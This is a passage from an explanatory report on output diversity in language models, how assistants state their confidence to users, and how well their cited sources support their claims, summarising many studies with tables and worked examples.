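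They also showed that perfect ordering would not solve the problem. Their proof assumes that each token's probability is a fixed fraction of the one ranked above it. A temperature low enough to keep out nearly all invalid tokens also favours the top few valid ones. As the validity requirement becomes stricter, the model loses about half or more of its possible variety at every step with more than one valid token, so at most about a thousandth of that variety remains after ten such steps.

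In these results, all valid answers count as equally desirable, which makes sense for random cities and story openings. But in a differential diagnosis, tuberculosis should come up more often than other diagnoses if the evidence favours it. Even ideal sampling would give each person only one diagnosis at a time, whereas a doctor needs to compare several.

### Asking for a list

Models can often describe a range of answers that they fail to produce. In one case from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model gave the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the spread the researchers wanted.

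Zhang and colleagues proposed Verbalized Sampling to counter the effect of raters' preference for typical text. The prompt asks the model for several answers, say five, with a probability for each. They reasoned that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, while a model asked for several gives a typical set, which contains some variety. In creative writing, they found 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as with a direct request, and larger models gained more. They reported no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

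They also tested a plain list, without probabilities. The first three rows of the table use an embedding measure from 0 to 100, and the last three use human ratings from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One answer | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embeddings | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, embeddings | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, embeddings | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
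| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Measured with embeddings, the plain list produced 59 to 89% of the gain. Human ratings fit this result for jokes, but raters saw almost no benefit from a plain list of stories, so the probabilities may have helped with stories.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that asking for as many valid answers as possible works about as well. They scored each set of answers by "diversity coverage", the total quality of its distinct answers as a percentage of the best possible total. They also tried adding probabilities to their own prompt, collecting 50 answers per question from two 2024 models on two sets of questions. Coverage rose slightly in one of the four comparisons and fell in the other three. For GPT-4o on open-ended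 questions, it fell from 11.0% to 8.7%.

On newer models, Verbalized Sampling still produces varied answers, but they can be of lower quality. *Creative Priming* (2026) tested a version that asks for unlikely responses. With GPT-5-nano, an automated judge gave ordinary answers an average of 90.6 and the unlikely ones 83.2. With GPT-5.4, the scores were 89.7 and 85.2. Very small models may be unable to follow the format. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave every outcome a probability of zero in 46 of 100 tests of the published prompt.

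Plain lists also lower the quality of answers. When Liu and colleagues picked a model at random for each question and asked for one answer at a time, 50 attempts produced 13.7 distinct answers with an average quality score of 4.9. Asking for lists produced 27.8 distinct answers, but the score fell to 3.7. Answers got worse further down the list, and on another set of questions they were up to two-thirds shorter.

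The probabilities in Verbalized Sampling are meant to describe how likely each response is to be given, not how likely it is to be true. A "0.12" beside a story about a bear, for example, doesn't measure whether the story is correct. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for a "percentage" or a "confidence" instead of a probability also increased variety. But a patient who sees "tuberculosis, 0.40" will read the number as a medical estimate, and the method doesn't ensure that the estimate is accurate.

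### Choosing a model for each question

Liu and colleagues also compared 18 open models from four families on requests from real users. The best single model reached 23.8% coverage. Choosing the best model for each question in hindsight would have reached 33.0%. They trained a router, a small program that predicts from the question which model will do best. Using it raised coverage to 26.3%, about a quarter of the possible gain. Taking half the answers from each of the router's top two choices raised coverage to 26.7%.

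Using the router took two to three times as long as using the best single model, because the router often chose a larger model. Its advantage was not statistically significant on a second set of questions. The advantage also depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for one answer at a time, the router trained on lists scored 14.8%, below the best single model's 18.5%.

The best single model had only a billion parameters. It ranked first because about 43 of its 50 answers were distinct, though their average quality was low. Such a list might suit someone looking for café names, but a doctor would have to rule out dozens of weak suggestions.

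### Training a model to answer with a set

Training for correctness normally rewards a model for giving one right answer. Suppose exactly one diagnosis is right, and the chances are 40% for tuberculosis, 30% for pneumonia, 20% for bronchitis and 10% for something else. A model that always names tuberculosis gets an average reward of 0.4 out of 1, and it would get less by always giving any other single answer.

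Multi-answer reinforcement learning, described in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), instead rewards the number of correct answers in a set. In the example, a set of the three named diagnoses earns 0.9 on average. A separate reward for distinct answers discourages the model from repeating tuberculosis three times.

A second version extends RLCR, the reward for honest confidence, to every answer in the set:

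reward = number of correct answers − (1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here K is the number of answers, qᵢ is the stated confidence in answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks and compared sets of three answers. For the model trained to give one answer, they either drew three separate responses or asked for a list. The results below are for the version without confidence rewards.

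| Task | Training and request | Correct answers per set | First answer right | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | One answer, drawn three times | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| Medical | One answer, asked for a list | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| Medical | Set of answers | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| Incomplete evidence | One answer, drawn three times | 0.17 | 19% | 1,466 |
| Incomplete evidence | One answer, asked for a list | 0.23 | 17% | 551 |
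| Incomplete evidence | Set of answers | 0.27 | 19% | 544 |
| Coding | One answer, drawn three times | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| Coding | One answer, asked for a list | 0.95 | 35% | 695 |
| Coding | Set of answers | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

In the medical task, the model received a patient's details and symptoms, and a diagnosis counted as correct if it exactly matched one on the dataset's list of plausible conditions. Training on sets produced more correct diagnoses, but the first one was right less often. Asking the single-answer model for a list lowered the accuracy of its first diagnosis by the same amount, from 50 to 42%. Training on sets produced more correct diagnoses than that list did, and its first diagnosis was just as accurate. In another comparison, ten sets of three contained about eight different diagnoses, while 30 separate answers from the single-answer model contained about four.

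The incomplete-evidence task used HotpotQA questions with necessary paragraphs missing, as in the RLCR experiment. The sets contained the right answer more often, and the first answer was as accurate as before. The size of the gain is uncertain, however, because two reported figures conflict. If an answer picked at random from a set is right 19% of the time, the average set must contain at least 0.19 correct answers, but the reported average is 0.17.

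In coding, the first answer also improved, from 29 to 49%. The list format accounts for part of this gain, since asking the single-answer model for a list raised its figure to 35%. Nearly all the programs in each set counted as different, but the test compared their structure rather than their method. In one published example, the task was to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the three programs both turned the numbers into text and compared the lengths, yet they counted as different.

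### Keeping a good single answer

Some questions need only one answer, such as the date of Einstein's birth, and someone who wants one good poem may prefer it to a list of weaker ones. For medical questions, the better model depends on how the reader will use the answer. Someone who will act only on the first diagnosis is more likely to get a correct one from the single-answer model (50%) than from the model that gives three (42%). A doctor who can test for all three diagnoses benefits more from the model that gives three.

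A developer can also train one model to give either varied answers or a single answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to vary its responses when its instructions assign it a numbered role, such as "role 3". The model is rewarded for variety only when its responses are above a quality threshold, which excludes strange or irrelevant text. Out of 100 responses to "Name a shade of blue", 40 were distinct, compared with 18 for the original model. Without a role number, the model gives one ordinary answer, and its average accuracy on general tests was 10.3 percentage points higher than the original model's.

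*PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses random noise in place of role numbers. It pairs each training prompt with several different good answers and adds noise to the model's internal representation of certain marker tokens. Training makes the model's answer depend on the noise, so new noise can produce a different answer. On story prompts, this raised a Qwen 2.5 model's variety score from 30.2 to 41.4 and its quality score from 36.1 to 51.0. Verbalized Sampling gave similar variety (42.1) but lower quality (42.3).

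### When a list misleads

A list can include the right diagnoses but misstate how likely they are. On the medical task, Puri and colleagues' model trained with confidence rewards had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 for its first diagnosis, compared with 0.02 for single-answer RLCR and 0.34 for ordinary correctness-reward training. On the incomplete-evidence task, however, its first answer had an ECE of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although fewer than 30% of the sets contained the right answer.

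Suppose a model lists three diagnoses, each with a 10% chance of being right. It should give each one 10%, which leaves a 70% chance that the cause is something else. If it gives each one 33% instead, the patient will conclude that the cause must be on the list, and the doctor may stop looking for other causes. The reward does little to discourage this, because the inflated figures raise the average penalty by only about 0.05. An interface could show the remaining 70% on a line for "none of these".

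Puri and colleagues' example of a patient who coughs up blood shows a similar pattern. In its reasoning, the model judged bronchitis less likely than pneumonia, but it then gave both 30%. It gave tuberculosis 40%, so the three add up to exactly 100%.

Readers also need to know whether more than one answer can be right. If only one of these diagnoses can be right, the figures add up to a 100% chance that the list contains it. If several can be right and they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 71%. Because the medical task counted every plausible condition as correct, a calibrated 40% for tuberculosis is the chance that it belongs on the list of conditions to consider, not the chance that the patient has it.

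## Telling users how sure the system is

Once a developer has a calibrated estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, they have to decide whether and how the assistant should tell users. It can give a number, use a word such as "probably", highlight doubtful passages in colour, attach a confidence level to each claim or to the whole answer, or say nothing. If it says nothing, users judge the answer by how it sounds.

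### What readers conclude from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people 40 answers each from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. Some saw the model's ordinary explanation. Others saw an explanation in which the researchers had told the model to say it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers then compared people's estimates with the model's internal confidence, computed from its probabilities.

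The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) and a discrimination score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would score 0.5.

| Model | Measure | Model's internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanation | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
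| GPT-3.5 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| PaLM 2 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | ECE | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | Discrimination | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right from wrong answers. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with explanations of around 100 words and 0.57 with only a nine-word statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

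The researchers simulated the results in the last column by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" only when confidence was 65% or less, and "sure" only when it was above 75%. They picked the cutoffs that worked best on the same data, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' ECE was 0.20 and their discrimination was 0.65, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

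Better-calibrated participants did not give better answers, however. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They had no other way to find the right answer, so knowing that the model's answer was doubtful did not help them correct it.

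### One answer stated three ways

Suppose a customer asks an assistant whether a spare part fits her washing machine. The assistant's answer, yes, has a 60% chance of being right. Ordering the wrong part would cost her $100, and a repair shop will settle the question for $20. She should pay for the check if

(1 − chance of being right) × cost of an error > cost of checking

Here the left side is 0.4 × $100 = $40, so she should check. She could skip the check only if the answer were at least 80% likely to be right.

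Suppose a user would lose $100 by ordering the wrong part, and checking the fit costs $20. If the assistant says "This part fits", she may take the answer to be 95% certain. She then expects to lose only $5 by skipping the check, so she orders the part. If the answer is only 60% likely to be right, her true expected loss is $40, twice the price of checking.

If the system says "This part probably fits", a buyer's choice depends on what probability she takes "probably" to mean. If she takes it to mean 60%, she checks before ordering, but at 85% she orders without checking because her expected loss is $15.

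If it says "I'm 60% sure that this part fits", she can do the sum and check.

A second customer can return a wrong part at a total cost of $30. His expected loss is $12, less than a check would cost, so he should order without checking. Both customers can use the stated probability to choose correctly, but a hedge may mislead the second customer too. If he takes "I'm not sure" to mean a 30% chance that the part is right, he expects to lose $21 and pays for a check he doesn't need.

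Adding a verbal label to a numerical estimate can bring back some of the ambiguity of words. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) found that describing a forecaster's confidence as low or high changed people's decisions even when they could also see the uncertainty in numbers. The effect was strongest near the point where the better decision switches from one option to the other.

### Different readings of the same cue

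Phrases that look like synonyms can have very different effects on how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of the time when it began "I'm pretty confident it's". They relied on it 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

The effect of confident or hedged wording also varies by language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that, compared with English, bilingual participants relied less on confident phrases in German and more on phrases at every level of confidence in Japanese. Translating hedges word for word may therefore change how much people rely on the assistant.

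Numbers avoid some of this, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites older findings that speakers tend to prefer words while listeners prefer numbers. But people also disagree about what a percentage from an assistant measures. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the assistant had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

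Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what the figure represents. An interface could do this with a line such as "about 6 in 10 answers with this label are right".

Percentages can also look more precise than they are. A developer would need about a thousand answers marked 63% to tell whether they are right 63% of the time or only 60%. Rounding to the nearest ten is more honest, though *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* warns that people with weak number skills may misread any percentage.

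### When the model's words don't match its confidence

Steyvers and colleagues chose the wording to fit the model's probabilities. Hedges are less reliable when the model chooses them itself. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, such as "I think", they collected the sentences in which a model used it and checked how often the model's other answers to the same question contradicted those sentences. They took fewer contradictions as a sign of higher internal confidence.

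This method allows a model to use words in its own way. If a model always said "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, readers could learn that unusual meaning. But the models used different phrases at nearly the same confidence. Within a set of questions, the typical spread between phrases was 8% of their average for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% for GPT-5. If the average confidence were 80%, those spreads would be about 6 and 13 percentage points.

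The meanings of the phrases also shifted with the subject. Estimating GPT-5's confidence from its choice of phrase gave an average error of 11 points on questions of the same kind and 26 points on other kinds. Most models kept their phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences. A reader can therefore learn more from whether such a model hedges than from which hedge it picks. Even then, a hedge reflects at best how consistently the model gives the same answer, and that answer can be wrong every time.

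Asking a model to give its confidence as a number does not by itself fix overconfidence. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) notes that models asked for their confidence usually give figures between 80 and 100%. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that should have been uncertain expressed certainty 14% of the time when it used words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to pick a number.

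Models may be overconfident partly because they are rating an answer they have already chosen. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to internal components that respond to the chosen answer, largely regardless of whether it is correct. Consistent with this, *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that models were less overconfident when they estimated their confidence without giving an answer.

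Numbers seem to do worse than words because of how models are trained. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) found that a model trained to give numbers did about as well as models trained to use words. It also suggests matching hedges to how each user understands them, so that someone who takes "probably" to mean 85% would see the word only when the model is about 85% confident.

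Showing users an inflated confidence estimate can do harm. In an experiment reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), people answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimated their chance of being right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, sometimes with the model's stated confidence, and could revise their own.

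Participants started out overconfident by about 4 percentage points. Seeing the model's answer added 4.2 points to their overconfidence, and seeing its confidence as well added 7.6. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points, and seeing the model's confidence didn't significantly change this gain. When the model was 80 to 90% confident, which was low for these models, its answers made people more overconfident without making them more accurate. Sun and colleagues show that this can leave people worse off overall if they decide how much to invest based on how likely they think they are to be right.

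### Trials of hedges, scores and highlights

In an early trial of hedging, run in 2023, 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. The AI assistant's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of them were wrong. Participants who saw the answers without hedges got 64% of the questions right. Those who saw half of the answers begin with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", got 73% right. Those who saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's unclear, but it seems", got 68% right, which was not significantly different from the result without hedges. Participants who had no assistant but could search the web got 74% right.

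The hedges appeared at random, so the trial also shows what a hedge costs when the answer is right. The first-person hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 percentage points on questions the assistant had answered correctly and raised it by 8.4 points on the others. By these figures, the hedge helps only when the answer has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong:

3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4) = 0.26

For the impersonal hedge, the loss was 11.7 points and the gain 15.2, so the break-even error rate is about 43%. These are rough estimates from a secondary analysis, but they show why results from a test in which the assistant was wrong half the time may not apply to a more accurate one. By these estimates, if an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and uses the first-person hedge on every answer, its users would get about 2% fewer questions right.

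Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used a similar design to compare ways of showing users how confident the system is. The 192 participants saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw one uncertainty bar for the whole answer, another saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red.

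| Display | Agreed with the assistant | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the assistant more often, although a warning should make them agree less. Scores for the whole answer or for each step made people less sure of their own answers. People also checked less with the step-by-step display, clicking a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no scores. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that this display let people judge the answer without leaving the page, but accuracy didn't rise significantly, so there is no sign that they judged it well.

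Word-by-word shading shows how probable each word was, but a word can be improbable merely because the model could have used a synonym. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) point out in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* that readers need to know this to interpret the colours. In their trial with 400 people, highlighting uncertain words changed reliance less than either of the other two methods.

Highlighting worked much better in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), where people were choosing a vehicle and colour marked doubtful figures for cargo space. When the model had made an error, the highlighting more than doubled the share of people who made the right choice. Participants who saw it were also more likely to ask a follow-up question. The average rating of the experience fell a little, from 4.2 without highlighting to 3.9 when only doubtful figures had a colour. Highlighting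 probably worked better here because the colour marked a whole fact, the fact affected the decision, and people could easily ask about it again.

Highlighting the facts that support an answer may also lead users to accept wrong answers, as *HoT* (2025) warns about its own highlighting method. As a remedy, it tested whether a second model could grade each highlight by confidence, so that an interface could fade the doubtful ones. Highlights in wrong answers got a low grade more than twice as often as those in right answers. But this happened only 13.8% of the time, so the other 86% of highlights in wrong answers would have looked fairly or fully reliable.

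The largest trial found only small effects. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots expressed high or low confidence with a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence. People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62. They also rated right answers only slightly higher than wrong ones (3.78 versus 3.63), although the wrong drug dose was five times the right one.

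Steyvers and colleagues found much stronger effects of wording. Their participants each judged 40 answers and could compare "sure" with "not sure", while Warren's participants saw a single screenshot and had nothing to decide. Regular users of an assistant also see many answers, but they may pay less attention than people in an experiment.

### Too many hedges, or too few

If an assistant hedges on every answer, the hedges don't help users decide which answers to check. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. If it hedges on 150 answers, including 80 of the wrong ones, then 53% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with 2.4% of the rest. A user who checks only the hedged answers will find 80 of the 100 errors. If the assistant hedges on all 1,000, a hedged answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the user has to check about 800 answers, instead of 150, to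 find 80 errors.

A permanent warning that the assistant can make mistakes also doesn't tell people where the errors are. Yet in Bo and colleagues' trial, it was the only method that improved people's decisions about when to rely on the assistant, and it did so on logic questions but not on estimates of how many beans were in a jar. A general warning may encourage people to think for themselves.

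Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid hedges. In the trial of medical answers, the first-person hedge that most improved accuracy also lowered people's willingness to rely on the assistant in future, from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, while the impersonal hedge did not. A company that chose by user satisfaction would probably use no hedge, or use the impersonal one even though it improved accuracy less.

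When a system sounds confident, users can lose trust in it later if they discover its errors. When Warren and colleagues revealed the right answer, trust rose by 0.45 points among people who had seen a correct answer and fell by 1.42 among those who had seen a wrong one. On average, trust fell further after a high-confidence cue than after a low-confidence cue. But outside an experiment, users may never learn that an answer was wrong, so an overconfident assistant can keep their trust for a long time.

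Some users notice signs of uncertainty even when the system doesn't label them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and they ended up agreeing with its wrong answer in 9 of 13 cases. One participant, however, saw it give 2008 and then 2006 as the year of Tesla's first car, asked three more rounds of questions, and reached the right answer. An assistant that generates several answers internally could show users where those answers differ, instead of presenting only one.

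### What to test before release

Bo and colleagues' experimental design is a good starting point for builders. Participants answer each question alone, see the assistant's answer, and then answer again, with a bonus for being right. When the participant and the assistant first disagree, the second answer shows whether the participant accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Builders need to count both errors, because the methods in the study reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally also reduced reliance on good advice. Counting only the wrong answers participants accepted would have made those methods look successful.

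The test should use the assistant's real answers and the confidence levels the system produces for them, with errors about as common as they will be in use. If errors are too rare to study, the builder can add more and then weight the results back to the normal rate. Participants should also estimate the chance that each answer is right, so that the builder can compute their ECE and discrimination as well as the model's.

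Studies of confidence displays should include a group that uses the assistant without a display and a group that has no assistant. Without the second group, first-person hedges would have looked like a success in the 2023 trial, even though people who searched for themselves did at least as well.

Builders should record what people do as well as what they report. In that trial, participants said they had used the linked sources for roughly two-thirds of the answers, but they clicked a link for only about a third. The test should also include decisions where checking takes time or money, as in the example of the spare part, because a display may change people's ratings without changing those decisions. People should see enough answers to learn what the cues mean in every language where the assistant will use them.

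## Showing where an answer comes from

Many assistants now search the web and put links beside what they write. Users can follow these links to check whether an answer deserves the level of doubt a confidence label suggests. Both the links and the range of sources an answer draws on depend on which pages the assistant searches, which it keeps and what it takes from them.

### From question to citation

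The assistant first turns the user's question into search queries, unless it answers from memory. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real users' questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and 8.8% of the answers had no citations. When the assistant does search, the wording of its queries limits which pages it finds. A search for a pesticide's "safety approval" will find different pages from a search for its "health risks", and a query in English will mostly find pages in English.

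A search program then fetches candidate pages from its index, which may leave out publishers that block it. A ranking program scores these pages for relevance and credibility and keeps the best. If it keeps ten pages and eight of them are rewrites of the same news agency report, the model has at most three separate accounts to work from.

The language model writes the answer from these pages. It may also add something from memory, merge two events into one or drop a qualification. Developers try to prevent this with instructions. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an experiment on how the presentation of documents affects which ones a model cites, instructs the model to use only the pages supplied and to cite a source for every factual sentence.

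Finally, the assistant attaches its links, which are an incomplete record of the earlier steps. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* that an assistant may visit a page without citing it, or cite a page that contributed little to the text. Wright and colleagues found that retrieval increases the variety of claims on average, but a user who sees only the final links can't tell what the assistant left out.

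### Links, support and training text

People use "transparency" to mean a link beside a claim, a linked page that supports the claim, or a trace from an answer to the training text behind it. An assistant can offer any one of these without the others.

An AI system can easily add a link to its answer, but someone has to read the page to know whether it supports the claim. Even if it does, the claim may not have come from that page. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that write the text first and look for citations afterwards. A link found this way still helps a reader check the claim, but it doesn't show why the model made it.

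Tracing an answer to training text is useful when the model answers from memory. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares a model's output with trillions of tokens of its training data. It finds the longest word-for-word matches, then retrieves and ranks the documents that contain them. If an assistant repeats a medical myth, the trace might lead to forum posts that put it in the same words. Building such a tool requires access to the training data, so it suits the Allen Institute's open Olmo models better than most commercial ones.

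A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned the claim from that document, since a common phrase may occur in thousands of others. The tool can also miss the real source if the model has changed the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of another method, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share. Paraphrasing would break up matches in prose in the same way.

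### Citation precision and recall

Researchers measure whether links support claims with two figures:

citation precision = links that support their claim / all links

citation recall = claims that their links support / all claims

Suppose someone asks why a town's swimming pool closed. The assistant makes five claims and gives four links.

| Claim | Link | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
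| The pool closed in March | Council notice | Yes |
| Its boiler had failed | Local newspaper | Yes |
| A new boiler would cost £400,000 | Engineering firm | No, it gives no price |
| The council voted against the repair | Council minutes | Yes |
| Most residents opposed the closure | None | – |

Three of the four links support their claims, so precision is 75%. The links support three of the five claims, so recall is 60%. Four of the five claims (80%) have a link beside them, so at a glance the page looks better supported than it is.

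A developer can improve either figure without making the answer much better. Removing the engineering firm's link raises precision to 100%, but recall stays at 60% and the answer still includes the price. Citing three more pages that confirm the closing date raises precision to 6 out of 7, or 86%, but supports no additional claims.

Neither figure measures whether an answer is true. The boiler may really cost £400,000, and the newspaper may be wrong about the failure. An answer can also score 100% on both measures while citing five pages that all take the same side of a dispute. The figures also describe only one run, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) criticizes earlier work on citation accuracy for ignoring whether an assistant would cite the same sources if someone asked again.

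### How often the sources support the claims

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, describes the best-known test of assistants on news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of four assistants. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages, and the report gives the share with significant problems.

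| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Some answers cited pages that did not contain the claim or did not exist, and others cited no sources. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, the answer relied on a satirical Radio France programme without labelling it as satire, and linked to a video from the *Telegraph*. Staff at the Finnish broadcaster Yle described many links as "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of research but don't support the text.

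These rates may overstate the problem in ordinary use. Each question included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which could lead the assistant to a poorly matched source when the broadcaster had little on the subject. The journalists may also have been harsh judges, because the assistants compete with their employers for an audience. But they knew their employers' work well and could spot distortions that an outsider would miss.

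The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between its two rounds, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, although the first round had used paid versions of three of the assistants. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures in July 2026, after the companies had replaced the tested models. More recently, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately but were inconsistent in attributing claims to sources.

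Onweller and colleagues audited "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. They gave 14 models 130 research questions. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, then had a language model judge whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
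|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Almost every link works and most lead to a page on the right topic, so a reader who only checks that a link looks right will usually be satisfied. To find the citations that don't support the claim, she has to look for the specific fact on the page.

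More searching made the citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on the agent's tool calls from 2 to 10 and then to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 46% and then to 17% for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 74% and then to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect the models mix up facts when combining many pages. A developer who has a model search more to bring in more viewpoints may therefore get less reliable citations for each one.

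The counting method probably lowers these figures. When a link came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no link of its own. If the link belonged only to the last sentence, the others would count as failures, and this can happen more often in long reports.

Other audits have produced very different numbers. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy between 40 and 80% across AI search engines and research agents. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark where accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search, and another where the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The audits and benchmarks used different questions, models and rules for a match, so none of these figures gives a general error rate for AI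 citations, but it would still be a mistake to assume that a linked claim has been checked.

### Which sources assistants cite

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links. According to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), ChatGPT used the *Guardian* in 58% of its answers, the *Telegraph* in 4% and the BBC in none. The BBC was also missing from Gemini's answers, but it appeared in 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and 36% of Perplexity's answers. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that, on average, a tool's most-linked outlet received 34% of its links to journalism, about four times as many as the next.

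Economists measure this kind of concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the percentage shares. Suppose one outlet has 34% of the links and eight others have 8.25% each. The index is

34² + 8 × 8.25² ≈ 1,700

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally popular outlets that would produce the same concentration, which here is about six. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, Nielsen (2026) uses an index of 2,000, equivalent to five equally popular outlets, as the threshold for a highly concentrated market. He found that the four AI tools scored far higher on the index than British news reading through search engines, social media or publishers' own sites did in 2017. Nielsen acknowledges that the comparison is rough, because the 2017 data is based on what people read and the AI data comes from invented questions.

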